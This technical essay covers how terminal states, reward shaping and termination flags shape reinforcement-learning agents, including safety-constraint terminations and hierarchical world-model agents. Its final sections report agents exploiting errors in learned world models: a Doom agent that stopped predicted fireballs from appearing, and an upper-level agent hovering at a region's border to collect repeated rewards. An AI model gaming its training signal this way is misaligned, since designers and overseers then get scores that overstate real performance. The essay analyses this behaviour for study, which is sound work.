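Every potential in the middle appears twice with opposite signs and cancels, leaving γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀) after N steps. The term Φ(s₀) is the same for every policy, since all of them start in s₀. If the task never ends, γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, then γ^N Φ(s_N) shrinks to zero as N grows. In that case, this kind of shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same. Ng, Harada and Russell show that no other kind of added reward has this guarantee without further assumptions about the task.

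In an episodic task, the sum of shaping rewards stops at the terminal state, which leaves the term γ^N Φ(s_N) in the return. This term depends on which ending the agent chose, so it can change the best policy. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two terminal states, each one step from the start. The reward is 0 for entering g₁ and 100 for entering g₂, so the agent should choose g₂. The potential is 1000 at g₁, 10 at g₂ and 0 at the start. Shaping changes the rewards to 1000γ for g₁ and 100 + 10γ for g₂, so the agent wrongly chooses g₁ for every γ above 10/99, or about 0.1.

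Grześ solves this by setting Φ to zero at the state where an episode terminates. His earlier proposal, to cancel the extra reward on the last step, doesn't work because the sum then ends one step sooner, at γ^(N−1) Φ(s_{N−1}) − Φ(s₀), and the potential of the state before the ending causes the same trouble. An identity in lecture slides from the University of Toronto gives a shorter argument. In a shaped task, the value of every state is its original value minus Φ(s). The terminal flag makes the value of an ending zero with and without shaping, so the identity can hold there only if Φ is zero.

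The rule preserves the policy that is best under the designer's reward, even when that policy is bad. For example, in the corridor without discounting, Φ could be minus the distance to the goal. It is then −20 at the start and would be −23 at the pit if endings did not have potential 0. Walking to the goal earns +1 of shaping on each of 20 steps, which raises its return from −20 to 0. Walking to the pit earns −1 on each of the first two steps, then +22 on the third, when the agent moves from a cell with potential −22 into an ending with potential 0. The shaping again adds up to +20, so the pit's return rises from −3 to 17 and is still 17 points better than the goal's.

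If a designer forgets the rule and leaves the potential of the pit at −23, the last step earns −1 instead of +22, the return for the pit is −6, and the agent heads for the goal. The mistake has the same effect as a pit penalty of 23, which is above the threshold of 17. It happens to help here, but it does harm in Grześ's example, so a penalty is a more dependable way to keep the agent out of the pit.

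Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, conclude that shaping of this form cannot create an incentive to end at the goal. That incentive has to come from the original reward, which must be higher for reaching the goal than for an ordinary step. They also show that adding a constant c to the reward for every ordinary step is the same as shaping with a constant potential of −c/(1 − γ). Since the potential at an ending has to be zero, the amount added on the last step should be c/(1 − γ) instead of c. In episodic pole-balancing with γ = 0.99, a designer who subtracts 2 from the reward for each ordinary step would have to subtract 200 on the step when the pole falls to keep the agent balancing.

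Even shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged can mislead an agent early in training. Müller and Kudenko recommend shifting the potential by a constant so that the shaped rewards fit the agent's initial value estimates, but they note a drawback. Suppose that each step gives a reward of −1, γ is 0.99 and all estimates start at zero. Their method adds 1 to the reward for every ordinary step, which cancels the penalty, and 100 to the reward for any step that ends the episode. Over a whole episode, these changes add the same amount to every policy's discounted return. But at first the agent learns only that endings give a reward of about 100, whether they are pits or goals, and it may spend much of its exploration trying to reach whichever one it found first.

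They also ask for a potential of zero where a time limit cuts an episode off. This is correct if the learner treats the cutoff as a real ending. But if the learner keeps V(s′) in its target at the cutoff, as Pardo and colleagues recommend, the shaped V(s′) already contains −Φ(s′), so the shaping reward must keep its Φ(s′) term to cancel it.

### Setting the value of an ending deliberately low

The remedies so far change the rewards or the discount but keep the value after an ending at zero. *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State* (Kobayashi, 2023) changes that value instead. Kobayashi argues that if the value is too low, the agent keeps looking for something better even after it has succeeded, which only wastes time. If the value is too high, the agent may learn to repeat a failure and never recover. He therefore wants the value to be too low whatever rewards the user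 has chosen.

His target for a step that ends the episode is

r + γV(s′) − U

where V(s′) is the agent's own estimate for the terminal state and U is a penalty that is never negative. U grows with two gaps. One is the difference between V(s′) and V(s), and the other is the difference between V(s) and r/(1 − γ), the value of receiving the last reward forever. Both are small if the agent's situation had settled down before the episode stopped, as when a robot arm is resting on its target. They tend to be large when something changed suddenly, as in a fall.

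In the numerical example from the first section, r is −1, γ is 0.9 and both V(s) and V(s′) are −8. The usual target is −8.2 if the episode continues and −1 if it ends. With his default settings, Kobayashi's formula gives U = 0.21 and a target of −8.41 for ending. This makes ending slightly worse than continuing, instead of about seven points better.

He compared three ways of handling an ending, each with one learning algorithm based on PPO and one based on soft actor-critic (SAC), which updates its policy directly through its value estimates. One of the tasks was to balance a double pendulum in a simulator called Mujoco. The original reward is positive, and Kobayashi subtracted 10 to make it always negative. These are the mean scores of 12 trained agents, in the original reward:

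| Value after an ending | PPO-based | SAC-based |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 35.6 | 35.5 |
| The agent's estimate V(s′) | 61.2 | 6,442.9 |
| Deliberately low | 6,019.9 | 8,132.1 |

With zero, both algorithms learned to let the pendulum fall. With the original positive rewards, zero gave scores of 5,500.9 and 8,662.3. In the middle row, the learner ignores the terminal flag and treats the last step like any other. This worked for the SAC-based algorithm, but the PPO-based one failed with positive rewards too.

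Kobayashi's robot experiment shows why ignoring the flag is risky even with SAC. The robot was a chain of five motorised joints hanging from a bar, and its task was to swing as far as possible. All its rewards were negative, and an attempt ended in failure when a motor drew more than 1 ampere. With a terminal value of zero, the robot learned to overload a motor as fast as it could. It also kept failing when the flag was ignored, because the current didn't affect its rewards, so failure didn't affect its value estimates. The robot learned to swing while keeping the current down only when the terminal value was set deliberately low. Each method had only three training runs, but the failures match what the theory predicts.

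However, the method lowers the value of successful endings as well as failures. It also relies on V(s′) for terminal states, which the agent has little data to learn from because it never acts there. On a simulated arm with negative rewards, the PPO-based algorithm scored −11.4 with the method and −8.6 with a terminal value of zero, probably because the agent explored too much. On a cart-pole task that rewarded only success, the SAC-based algorithm scored 66.4 with the method and 134.7 when it ignored the flag. Kobayashi describes the formula for U as partly heuristic and suggests that a better method would treat different kinds of endings differently. A user who already knows which endings are failures can do so by giving those endings an explicit penalty.

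### Endings as safety constraints

Some designers deliberately end episodes in states the agent should never enter. If continuing is worth more than zero, this punishes the agent by cutting off its future, which can keep it away from those states.

Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021) work out this idea in *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* for tasks with a safety limit, such as crossing a maze without touching lava. They end the episode as soon as the agent breaks the limit and give it a final reward r_e. They prove that the best policy in the changed task is the best safe policy in the original one, provided r_e is low enough. The proof compares the highest return of any safe policy with r_e plus the highest return that an unsafe policy can collect up to and including the violation. Lowering r_e reduces only the second quantity, so the safe policy has the higher return once r_e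 is low enough.

In Sun and colleagues' maze, the agent receives +30 for every step at the target and −0.1 for every other step, and an episode has 32 steps. An agent that never finds the target therefore loses at most 3.2. If touching the lava carried no penalty, that agent would do better to touch it and end the episode at once. Sun and colleagues set r_e to −10, which makes the lava worse than wandering for the whole episode, so even an agent that doesn't yet know the way has a reason to stay out. Combined with a network that remembers the last few steps, their method succeeded in 10 of 10 runs on an easy maze and 8 of 10 on a hard one. Three existing methods succeeded in at most 4 and 2 runs, respectively.

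Early endings can also save training time, because the agent doesn't have to learn how to behave in states it should never reach. In simulated running tasks, where an episode ends if the robot falls, Sun and colleagues removed the usual survival bonus and trained agents with and without the early ending. Only the agents trained with the early ending learned to run.

A very low r_e makes agents overcautious. In navigation tasks, Sun and colleagues found that lower values led to fewer violations but less reward. Ending the episode at the first violation may even make a task impossible. In one of their examples, the agent is surrounded by a forbidden strip that the rules allow it to cross once. If every crossing ends the episode, the agent never finds out what lies on the other side.

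This problem is worse for robots with many constraints. In *CaT*, Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024) trained a four-legged robot under more than 60 limits on quantities such as joint torque, speed and contact force. An untrained robot nearly always breaks at least one of them. When the researchers ended the episode at every violation, the robot earned no reward and learned nothing.

Their own method, constraints as terminations, replaces the flag with a probability δ that grows with the size of the violation. Say the torque limit is 3 newton-metres, the largest recent excess is about 2, and the maximum probability for this constraint is 0.25. A torque of 4 exceeds the limit by 1, half of the recent maximum, so δ is 0.125. The simulation itself carries on, and only the learner's arithmetic changes:

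(1 − δ)(r + γV(s′))

For a few constraints, such as not hitting the ground with a knee, the maximum termination probability is 1, and a large violation removes all future reward. For the others, the maximum rises from 0.05 to 0.25 during training, so the robot can make mistakes and learn to recover from them. On flat ground in simulation, the trained robots exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time. Robots trained with a competing method exceeded it 8% of the time and earned less reward.

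*Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Capture and Detumbling of Non-Cooperative Targets* (2026) applies the same principle to spacecraft that catch tumbling objects. It suits this task because it evaluates every step separately, so a spacecraft cannot make up for a hard impact by behaving well afterwards. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varies it by multiplying the discount by exp(−λc), where c is the total size of the violations and λ sets the strictness. This factor never reaches zero, so no violation completely removes the value of future rewards. The true terminal flag stays in the formula as a separate factor.

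All these methods depend on the sign of r + γV(s′). If continuing is worth 80, a δ of 0.125 reduces the target to 70, so the agent learns to avoid the violation. The same δ raises a target of −8 to −7, so the agent learns to violate the constraint. Chane-Sane and colleagues assume that rewards are never negative, and say that this loses no generality because a designer can add a constant to any rewards that have a lower limit. But adding 2 to every reward in the corridor would make both the goal and the pit repulsive. The assumption is harmless only if violations are the only endings the agent can bring about. Sun and colleagues' r_e doesn't have this problem, because it applies only to violations.

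Robot rewards often break the assumption by accident. A typical reward pays for progress and subtracts penalties for jerky movement or wasted energy. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) points out that δ shrinks these penalties along with the rest of the reward. If a robot earns 0.5 for progress and loses 2 for jerky movement, its reward for the step is −1.5. A violation with δ = 0.5 raises that to −0.75, and as δ approaches 1 the penalty disappears however violently the robot moves. The paper makes every term non-negative, so the robot earns a bounded reward for moving smoothly instead of a penalty for jerking.

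With only positive rewards, though, the reward at each step works like a survival bonus, and the robot may stop in front of difficult terrain. One of Chane-Sane and colleagues' two controllers earned positive rewards for following a commanded speed. On the real robot, it often would not climb stairs sideways and succeeded in only 42.5% of attempts. The other controller treated the commanded speed as one more constraint, so standing still on the stairs also risked its future reward. It climbed them in 85% of attempts but broke the torque limit more often (1.8% of the time versus 0.3%).

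## Goal-seeking agents that see their world model's terminal flags

Schiewer and colleagues built a goal-seeking agent whose reward and terminal flag belong to different tasks. This problem is less visible than those in the mazes and the robot tasks, where the reward and terminal flag belonged to the same task, even when they fitted together badly.

### One world model, two tasks

Schiewer and colleagues built a two-level hierarchy so that one agent could make the large decisions and another could work out the details. Each level has its own world model. The lower model predicts the environment one step at a time, while the upper model jumps eight steps at a time (four in one task). To train the upper model, they cut recorded episodes into chunks of eight steps. A chunk's reward is the average of its steps' rewards, and its terminal flag is 1 if any of its steps ended the episode.

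During a task, the upper agent picks an abstract action, a short list of numbers that stands for eight ordinary actions. The upper world model predicts where this would lead, as a state of the lower world model. That state is the goal, and the lower agent has eight steps to reach it by any route.

The lower agent learns to reach goals in imagined rollouts, where its reward depends on how close it is to the goal. It doesn't need the environment reward that the world model predicts, but its update target requires a terminal flag, which the model outputs for every state.

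That flag is correct for the other lower-level agent, which maximises the environment's reward. In Nav2d, the simplest test task, this agent moves across an open field and receives −0.01 per step until it enters a circular target region. Entering the region ends the episode, so the penalties stop.

Now suppose the upper agent sends the goal-seeking agent to some other point on the field. The target region is then just another place at some distance from the goal. If the flag applies there, it sets the value of everything that follows to zero. Zero is also the highest value possible under a distance penalty, so the agent gets the same credit as if it were staying at its goal.

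### Distance penalties and absorbing regions

One of the two rewards that Schiewer and colleagues consider is minus the distance to the goal. Without discounting, walking to a goal ten steps ahead returns −45, as in the first corridor. If a terminal region lies two steps to the side, walking there takes the agent slightly farther from the goal, to distances of 10.05 and 10.20, but the penalties stop after those two steps. The return is about −20, so the agent ends the episode instead of walking to the goal.

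The terminal region could be farther away and still win. This table shows how far, if it always lies at a right angle to the direction of the goal:

| Steps to the goal | Return for reaching the goal | Farthest ending the agent prefers | Return for that ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −6 | 1 step away | −4.1 |
| 8 | −28 | 3 steps away | −24.9 |
| 10 | −45 | 4 steps away | −41.5 |
| 20 | −190 | 9 steps away | −186.9 |

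The total penalty for reaching a goal grows with the square of the goal's distance, while the penalty for a short detour to an ending grows in proportion to that distance. The agent therefore gives up on its goal when an ending is a little less than half as far away, or closer. By this arithmetic, the absorbing region around an ending shrinks as the goal gets nearer, and a goal three steps away is worth reaching even with an ending right beside the agent. With a stride of eight steps, most goals would be far enough away for the problem to arise.

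These figures assume that the agent can stay on its goal without penalty. If it instead drifts an average of a tenth of a step away, it incurs a penalty of 0.1 per step, and with γ = 0.99 the value of being at the goal is −10. Walking from the goal to an ending three steps away incurs a total penalty of 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. Rather than stay near the goal, the agent would then do better to approach it and leave to end the episode, or to skip the goal altogether.

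An agent in a world model can learn this without first entering the terminal region. Schiewer and colleagues train their agents by following the slope of the predicted return back through the world model. The slope shows how a small change in each action would raise or lower that return. In the target r + γ(1 − d)V(s′), a higher d raises the target whenever V(s′) is negative. In the example, V(s′) is −36 after the first step towards the goal. With γ = 1, raising the predicted chance of an ending there from 0 to 0.1 adds 3.6, nearly half of what the agent would gain by being one step closer to its goal. A slight rise in the predicted probability is therefore enough to start turning the agent away from its path to the goal.

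The harm depends on the task. In Nav2d, the terminal region is also the upper agent's final destination, so a lower agent that ignores its assigned goal and goes there finishes the task early. In a task with a pit, the same behavior ends the episode in failure. The upper agent can't correct this by choosing better goals unless it keeps them very close, because more distant goals make the pit more attractive.

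### Similarity rewards and goals the agent avoids

The alternative reward is the dot product of the goal and current state vectors, divided by the squared length of the longer one. It equals 1 when the state matches the goal and 0 when the two are at right angles. When they point in roughly the same direction, the reward is positive and grows as the agent approaches the goal.

Schiewer and colleagues found that terminal states became repulsive under positive rewards of this kind. When the goal was itself a terminal state, the agent often failed to reach it or took a poor route to it. They attributed this to the avoidance the agent had learned in training.

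Suppose the similarity is 0 at ten steps from the goal and rises by 0.1 per step, and entering the goal ends the episode. An agent that walks directly into the goal collects 0.1 + 0.2 + … + 1 = 5.5. An agent that stops one step short has collected 4.5 and receives another 0.9 for every step it waits, so after waiting two steps it has 6.3. At γ = 0.99, waiting there indefinitely has a discounted return of 90, compared with 1 for stepping into the goal.

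In Nav2d this is a worse fault than the absorbing region. The upper agent eventually has to send the lower agent into the target region, because nothing else stops the penalties before the 50-step time limit. A lower agent that hovers at the edge has a return that looks excellent, but it turns a ten-step trip with a total penalty of about 0.1 into a full episode with a penalty of 0.5.

Repulsion is useful when the terminal state is a pit and the goal lies beyond it, because an agent with positive rewards then has a good reason to walk around the pit. But the flag marks pits and finished tasks in the same way, and a goal-seeking agent needs to avoid pits while still entering states that finish a task when told to.

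The dot product can also be negative, when the state and the goal point in opposite directions. An agent that starts in such a state could find an ending attractive at first and repulsive once it gets closer to its goal. This depends on how states are represented, and cannot happen if, for instance, they are positions with only positive coordinates.

Schiewer and colleagues give no measurements of these effects. They say the absorbing region can occur and report finding the repulsive ending, but they name no task, give no number of runs and do not compare agents that see the environment's flag with agents that don't. The preprint has no appendix, and the journal version refers to its supplement only for a figure about another problem. Nav2d is the only one of the four test tasks whose description includes a place that ends the episode.

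Schiewer and colleagues compared the two rewards on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, with three training runs each. The dot product reached higher scores but varied much more between runs and sometimes collapsed to below chance, while the distance penalty was slower and steadier. They suspect that sudden jumps in the dot product caused the collapses. The robot runs until it has used up its allotted actions, so this comparison gives little evidence about endings. The full hierarchy's scores don't settle the matter either. It matched an ordinary single-level agent at best, and they mainly blame the upper agent, which exploited places where its world model's predicted rewards and endings did not line up. The arithmetic makes both of the lower agent's faults easy to believe, but their size is unknown.

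### Training without the flag

Hiding the environment's flag from the goal-seeking agent remedies this, because the sign of the reward then no longer matters, as in any task that never ends. It also creates two new difficulties.

In their preprint, Schiewer and colleagues report that, without any flag, goal-seeking agents in navigation tasks jittered around their goals. The episode doesn't end when such an agent arrives, so it can only stay close to keep its penalties low or its rewards high. An agent in Nav2d could in principle stand still, since its action is a displacement. But the agents also received a bonus for varied actions, to encourage exploration, and this probably kept them moving.

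The jittering carried over from the world model to the real environment, where it showed up as longer episodes with lower reward. Those episodes then became training data for both world models and all the agents. The only account of this is a short description in the preprint, which the journal version leaves out.

The other difficulty is that imagined rollouts now continue past real endings. Recorded episodes stop at the terminal state, so the world model has no training data for steps that start from one. When the goal-seeking agent enters a terminal state in a rollout, by accident or because it is the goal, the model has to extrapolate. It may generalise sensibly, for example by treating the target region in Nav2d as more open field, but it may also produce impossible states, and the agent will learn from those as readily as from any others.

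### A terminal flag for reaching the goal

Schiewer and colleagues deal with both difficulties by giving the goal-seeking agent its own flag, computed from its reward, which ends the rollout when the agent reaches its goal. They also take each rollout's starting state and goal from real episodes, so that the agent can reach every goal. If the goal is a terminal state, the agent's flag ends the rollout where the environment would, so the model doesn't have to predict any states after it.

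Both versions of the paper print the formula for the flag as

d = σ((r + (p + c)/2) × (σ_max − σ_min)/(p − c))

Here σ is the sigmoid, which turns any number into a probability. For example, σ(−5) = 0.007, σ(0) = 0.5 and σ(5) = 0.993. The reward r is minus the distance to the goal. The constant p is the reward at which the probability of ending should start to rise, and c is the reward at which that probability should reach one. The recommended values are p = −0.01, c = −0.0001, σ_min = −5 and σ_max = 5.

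With these values, the printed formula doesn't do what the text describes. The fraction on the right is 10/(−0.0099), or about −1,010. At the goal, r is 0 and the first bracket is −0.00505, so d = σ(5.1) = 0.994, as it should be. But farther from the goal, r becomes more negative, so the product of the two negative numbers grows and d moves even closer to 1. Every step would count as an ending, and the agent would choose each move based only on how far from the goal it would be afterward.

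Two signs need to change:

d = σ((r − (p + c)/2) × (σ_max − σ_min)/(c − p))

This is a correction, and neither version of the paper contains it. It gives the intended behaviour:

| Distance to the goal | Flag as printed | Flag with corrected signs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.994 | 0.994 |
| 0.005 | 1.000 | 0.51 |
| 0.01 | 1.000 | 0.007 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.000 |

Both changes are necessary. Correcting only the first bracket gives a flag that is near 0 at the goal and near 1 everywhere else, and correcting only the fraction gives a flag that is near 0 everywhere. Replacing r with −r in the printed formula gives the corrected one, so the most likely explanation is that r stood for the distance when someone wrote the formula. The paper has a similar mistake in its update target, which multiplies the next state's value by the terminal probability d, although the factor is 1 − d according to the text.

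The effect of the generated flag depends on the sign of the reward, just as it does for the environment's flag. A distance penalty makes ending the episode at the goal attractive, as the designer wants. With a positive similarity reward, the agent would stop just outside the threshold and collect nearly 1 per step. Schiewer and colleagues define their flag only for the distance penalty.

They also note that p and c may need tuning for other tasks. The flag comes on only within a distance of 0.01, and the world model's states have a random component, so two visits to the same place may give somewhat different states. If that difference is usually larger than 0.01, the flag never comes on and the agent again has no endings. For the navigation tasks, they measured the distance between reconstructed observations, such as positions, instead of raw model states. The agents learned slightly faster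 this way, and a sensible threshold is easier to choose for a position than for a long list of abstract numbers.

The new flag stays near 0 when an imagined rollout crosses a real terminal state on the way to some other goal, so the simulation continues. If a pit lies halfway along the direct route to a goal, the agent may walk over it in the rollout as if it were solid ground. The agent then learns to take the direct route, and in the real environment the episode ends at the pit. The upper agent sees the environment's flags and can learn to avoid goals beyond the pit, but it only chooses destinations, so it cannot steer the lower agent around the pit. Adding a penalty for entering the pit to the distance reward would give the lower agent a reason to go around it.

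### Other ways to end the pursuit of a goal

The two faults come from rewarding the goal-seeking agent for closeness at every step. If the agent were instead rewarded for how much each step reduced its distance to the goal, its undiscounted return would be its starting distance minus its final distance. In the example with the terminal region to the side, reaching the goal would give a return of 10, and the detour would give 10 − 10.2 = −0.2. The agent would have no reason to end the episode early, and at a terminal goal it would gain nothing by waiting outside. Schiewer and colleagues did not try such a reward.

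*Planning from Pixels Using Inverse Dynamics Models* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2020) gives the agent a reward of 1 when it reaches the goal, which ends the episode, and 0 at every step before that. If the agent arrives after T steps, its return is γ^T. With γ = 0.99, a goal ten steps away is worth 0.90 and one 20 steps away 0.82, so waiting outside the goal lowers the return. Ending the episode anywhere else, such as in a pit, is worth 0, the same as never arriving, so the agent has no incentive to do it as long as it has some chance of reaching the goal.

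The drawback is that the agent can't tell whether it is getting closer to the goal. Paster and colleagues point out that the action sequences that miss a goal often vastly outnumber those that reach it, so they train a model on recorded episodes to predict which actions led from one state to another. For each action in a possible plan, the agent compares how likely that action is when the goal is known with how likely it is otherwise. The ratio shows how much the action improves the chance of reaching the goal, and the agent uses it to build promising plans.

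A plan can also contain an end token, which the agent uses to declare that it has finished. Paster and colleagues tested how much this matters for balancing a pole on a cart, using the same trained model with three rules for ending. Under the first rule, the agent could stop the episode as soon as it was in the right position. Under the second, it had to be there at a fixed final step and planned for that. Under the third, it also had to be there at the final step but kept taking the shortest path to the goal. The agent succeeded most often when it could stop early and least often when it kept taking the shortest path.

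This result is also relevant to the hierarchy. The flag that Schiewer and colleagues generate exists only in training. In the real environment, the lower agent has a fixed number of actions for each goal, so if it reaches the goal after five of its eight steps, it must still act for the remaining three. Its training rewarded it for reaching the goal and gave it little reason to prefer any particular action afterwards. Schiewer and colleagues do not report how much jittering remained with the generated flag.

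Letting an agent stop early can also make its method look better in comparisons. After 500,000 steps of training on the cart task, Paster and colleagues' agent reached 97% of its goals, while two earlier methods reached 1% and 9%. Their agent could choose when to stop, but the earlier methods received the time remaining as an input, which suggests that they had to be at the goal when time ran out. Part of the gap may therefore come from the difference in how episodes ended.

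*Reset-free Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (2024) trains a goal-seeking policy in imagined rollouts, with a learned measure of distance as its reward. Nobody returns the agent to the start after an attempt, so it also practises reaching the starting states and learns to reset the task itself.

According to Schiewer and colleagues, most goal-conditioned hierarchies use a fixed number of steps per goal, which avoids the question of when to hand control back. The system can instead learn when each stretch of behaviour should end. This suits tasks such as walking to the door of a room, which takes longer from some places than from others. But Schiewer and colleagues note that, without extra constraints, systems that learn these endings tend to end up with either single-step stretches or one stretch that lasts the whole episode.

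## How agents exploit errors in predicted endings

Hiding the environment's terminal flag protects a goal-seeking agent, but an agent that maximises the environment's own reward needs the flag. A world model only predicts this flag, so it can miss an ending and continue where the real environment would stop, or predict a false ending and stop where the real environment would continue.

The value of continuing determines which errors are worth seeking. If continuing is worth more than zero, a missed ending lets the agent collect rewards it could not really get. A false ending helps when continuing is worth less than zero, because it spares the agent penalties it would really receive. A false ending in the first case, or a missed ending in the second, makes a state look worse than it is, so the agent stays away.

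| | Continuing is worth more than zero | Continuing is worth less than zero |
|---|---|---|
| Missed ending | The agent seeks it | The agent avoids it |
| False ending | The agent avoids it | The agent seeks it |

Training makes actions with a high predicted return more likely, whether or not the prediction is accurate, so an agent can exploit the model's errors without detecting them.

### The value of a wrong flag

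Suppose the agent can stay in a place where the model predicts a reward r and a termination probability d at every step. The value of staying there satisfies V = r + γ(1 − d)V, which gives

V = r/(1 − γ(1 − d))

If a step gives a reward of 1 and really ends the episode, d should be 1 and the value is 1. If the model predicts d = 0.1 instead, then with γ = 0.99 the value is 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.9), or about 9.2, because the agent expects to collect the reward repeatedly.

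If every step gives a reward of −0.01 and nothing nearby ends the episode, the predicted probability of ending, d, should be 0 and the value should be −0.01/(1 − 0.99) = −1. A false d of 0.1 at every step raises the value to about −0.09.

| Predicted d | Value with +1 per step | Value with −0.01 per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | −1 |
| 0.01 | 50.3 | −0.50 |
| 0.1 | 9.2 | −0.09 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | −0.02 |
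| 0.9 | 1.1 | −0.011 |
| 1 | 1 | −0.01 |

The bottom row gives the correct value for a missed ending, and the top row gives it for a false one. Predicting 0.9 instead of 1 raises the value of the missed ending by only 11%, while predicting 0.01 instead of 0 removes half of the penalty. A model therefore has to be badly wrong about a real ending before the agent gains much from the error, but even a very small predicted probability of a false ending is enough to attract an agent that receives penalties.

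An agent can profit from a missed ending only where the model predicts the reward but not the ending that comes with it. Uncertainty about where the ending lies is not enough. Suppose entering a region gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and the model predicts a probability p of entering at each step. A consistent model then predicts a reward of p and a termination probability d = p, so the value of staying is p/(1 − γ(1 − p)), which is never more than 1. When the two predictions don't match, the agent will even accept a smaller reward if d is low enough. A predicted reward of 0.2 with d = 0.01 is worth 10.1, more than a reward of 1 with d = 0.1.

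Short rollouts don't prevent this. With r = 1 and d = 0.1, the first 15 steps contribute 7.5 of the 9.2. Bootstrapping adds the rest, because the agent learned its value estimate for the last step from similar rollouts.

### Fireballs that never came

In an early example, *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent for a level of the video game Doom in which monsters across a room shoot fireballs at the player. The agent learned inside a world model that predicted the next frame and whether the agent would die in it. The agent's score was the number of steps it survived, so continuing was always worth more than zero.

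In some rollouts, the agent moved in ways that kept the model's monsters from ever firing, and fireballs that had begun to form disappeared. The terminal flag may have been accurate for every fireball that hit the agent, but the predicted frames left out the fireballs that would have ended the game. A model can thus miss an ending because of a mistake many steps earlier.

Ha and Schmidhuber's defence was to add noise. Their model draws each next frame at random from a predicted distribution, and a setting called the temperature controls how much the draws vary. A strategy that depends on one flaw in the model works less reliably when the draws vary more. In the conference version, *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), they report that a higher temperature helped stop the agent from exploiting the model's flaws. Agents that did well at higher temperatures generally did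 better in the normal setting. The agent they transferred to the real game had survived an average of 918 steps in the model.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes the case as an agent playing the model instead of the game. It also notes that the agent was a tiny network trained with CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that tries variants and moves towards those with the best scores. Schiewer and colleagues' agents follow the slope of the predicted return through the model, but this case shows that an agent can also find a model's weaknesses by trial and error.

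### Hovering at the border in Nav2d

Schiewer and colleagues examined missed endings in a modified version of Nav2d. They kept the usual penalty of 0.01 per step and added a one-time reward of 1 for entering the circular target region, where the episode ends. Going straight to the target is still the best policy, but their two-level system struggled notably more with the added reward than without it.

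In the recorded episodes, the agent moved quickly and directly to the region, then jittered around it for a few steps or moved away. The same jittering appeared in imagined rollouts of the upper world model, where the lower agent plays no part, so the lower agent's own difficulties with goals at terminal states are probably not the only cause. In some of these rollouts, the upper agent received positive rewards on several steps without a terminal flag of 1. This cannot happen in the real environment, where the reward comes only once and the episode ends with it.

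Schiewer and colleagues suspected a mismatch at the edge of the region. In the real environment, the reward and the ending begin at the same circle, but the model predicts them with separate outputs. Where the model has little data, the predicted reward may begin slightly farther out than the predicted ending. An upper agent that stays in this gap receives the reward repeatedly.

As a test, Schiewer and colleagues measured the share of training rollouts with more than one positive reward. They compared the upper agent with an ordinary agent trained in a single-level world model. The ordinary agent's share fell during training and settled at a low level after 15,000 to 20,000 steps in the real environment. The upper agent produced substantially more of these rollouts. They plot the shares but don't give numbers. The measure counts any reward above zero, and an ordinary step gives −0.01, so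 a slight prediction error could make that reward positive. Some of the counted rollouts may therefore be harmless.

Schiewer and colleagues got stronger evidence from a further test. They started episodes at random points on a ring around the target region and used a handwritten optimal policy to walk into it from every direction. They gave each world model the beginning of an episode (four steps for the lower model, one for the upper) and let it predict the rest, using either the actions the handwritten policy had taken or actions the trained agent proposed. They then plotted where the model predicted a positive reward and where it predicted an ending.

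In the single-level model, the two areas overlapped correctly under both the recorded actions and the agent's actions. In the upper model, they overlapped under the recorded actions but were severely mismatched under the agent's. The model and the starting points were the same, so the mismatch came from the actions the agent had learned to choose. A model that was generally poor at predicting the border would also have failed under the recorded actions.

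Some of the hovering may also come from how the upper model averages rewards over each chunk of eight steps. Schiewer and colleagues pad incomplete chunks and leave the padding out of the calculation. If this applies to the average, the upper agent gets a reward of 1 for entering the region on the first step of a chunk, but only (1 − 0.07)/8 = 0.12 for entering on the eighth. Even in a perfect model, the agent would then do better to wait just outside and enter at the start of the next chunk. This could cause a short delay at the border, but not several positive rewards in one rollout.

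### Why fresh data repaired only the lower model

An agent that exploits an error in its world model usually helps to correct it. When the agent tries the same behaviour in the real environment, it doesn't get the rewards the model predicted, and the next round of training on these new recordings corrects the error. Schiewer and colleagues give this as the main reason the ordinary agent's share of impossible rollouts fell. The share settled shortly after a phase of random exploration ended, so the agent was also trying fewer unusual actions and finding fewer new errors.

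The upper model doesn't get this correction because its actions are lists of numbers, which the system can't carry out directly as moves. The actions in its training data come from an encoder, a network that compresses recorded sequences of eight moves into such lists. These sequences cover only part of the space of lists that the upper agent can choose from.

Suppose the upper agent chooses a list that matches no real sequence of moves, and the model wrongly predicts a reward without an ending. The system turns this prediction into a goal, and the lower agent walks towards it with ordinary moves. The encoder then compresses those moves into a different list, so the new data improves the model's prediction for that list but not for the one the upper agent chose. Even if the encoder's lists spread more evenly over the space during training, the upper agent may find new gaps. Several unusual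 actions in a row make the errors worse, since each takes the model into a less familiar state.

To check how unfamiliar these states were, Schiewer and colleagues built a library, for each of their four tasks, of states that often occurred when the model ran on real data. They then measured how far the states in imagined rollouts were from the nearest state in the library. In the single-level model, the agent's actions led to states about as familiar as those reached with recorded actions, except in the running task, HalfCheetah. In the upper model, the agent's actions led to less familiar states than recorded actions did in every task but Pointmaze, a maze in which the agent rolls a ball. Unfamiliar states make exploitation possible but don't prove that it happened, as they acknowledge.

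Schiewer and colleagues tried sorting all recorded sequences into a fixed set of clusters and letting the upper agent choose only among the clusters. Every upper action then had real examples, so new data could again correct any error. But the agents performed poorly, perhaps because one cluster contained sequences with quite different results. The team instead added a little noise to the encoder's output, so that the model received slightly different lists for the same moves and learned to make similar predictions for similar lists. This made large errors between neighbouring actions less likely, but the upper agent in Nav2d still found errors to exploit.

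### Exploitation when every reward is negative

According to Schiewer and colleagues, the agent has nothing to exploit in the unmodified Nav2d, because entering the target region only stops the penalties and gives no extra reward to collect at the border. This is correct for missed endings, since if the model fails to predict the ending in the target region, the penalties appear to continue and the region looks less attractive.

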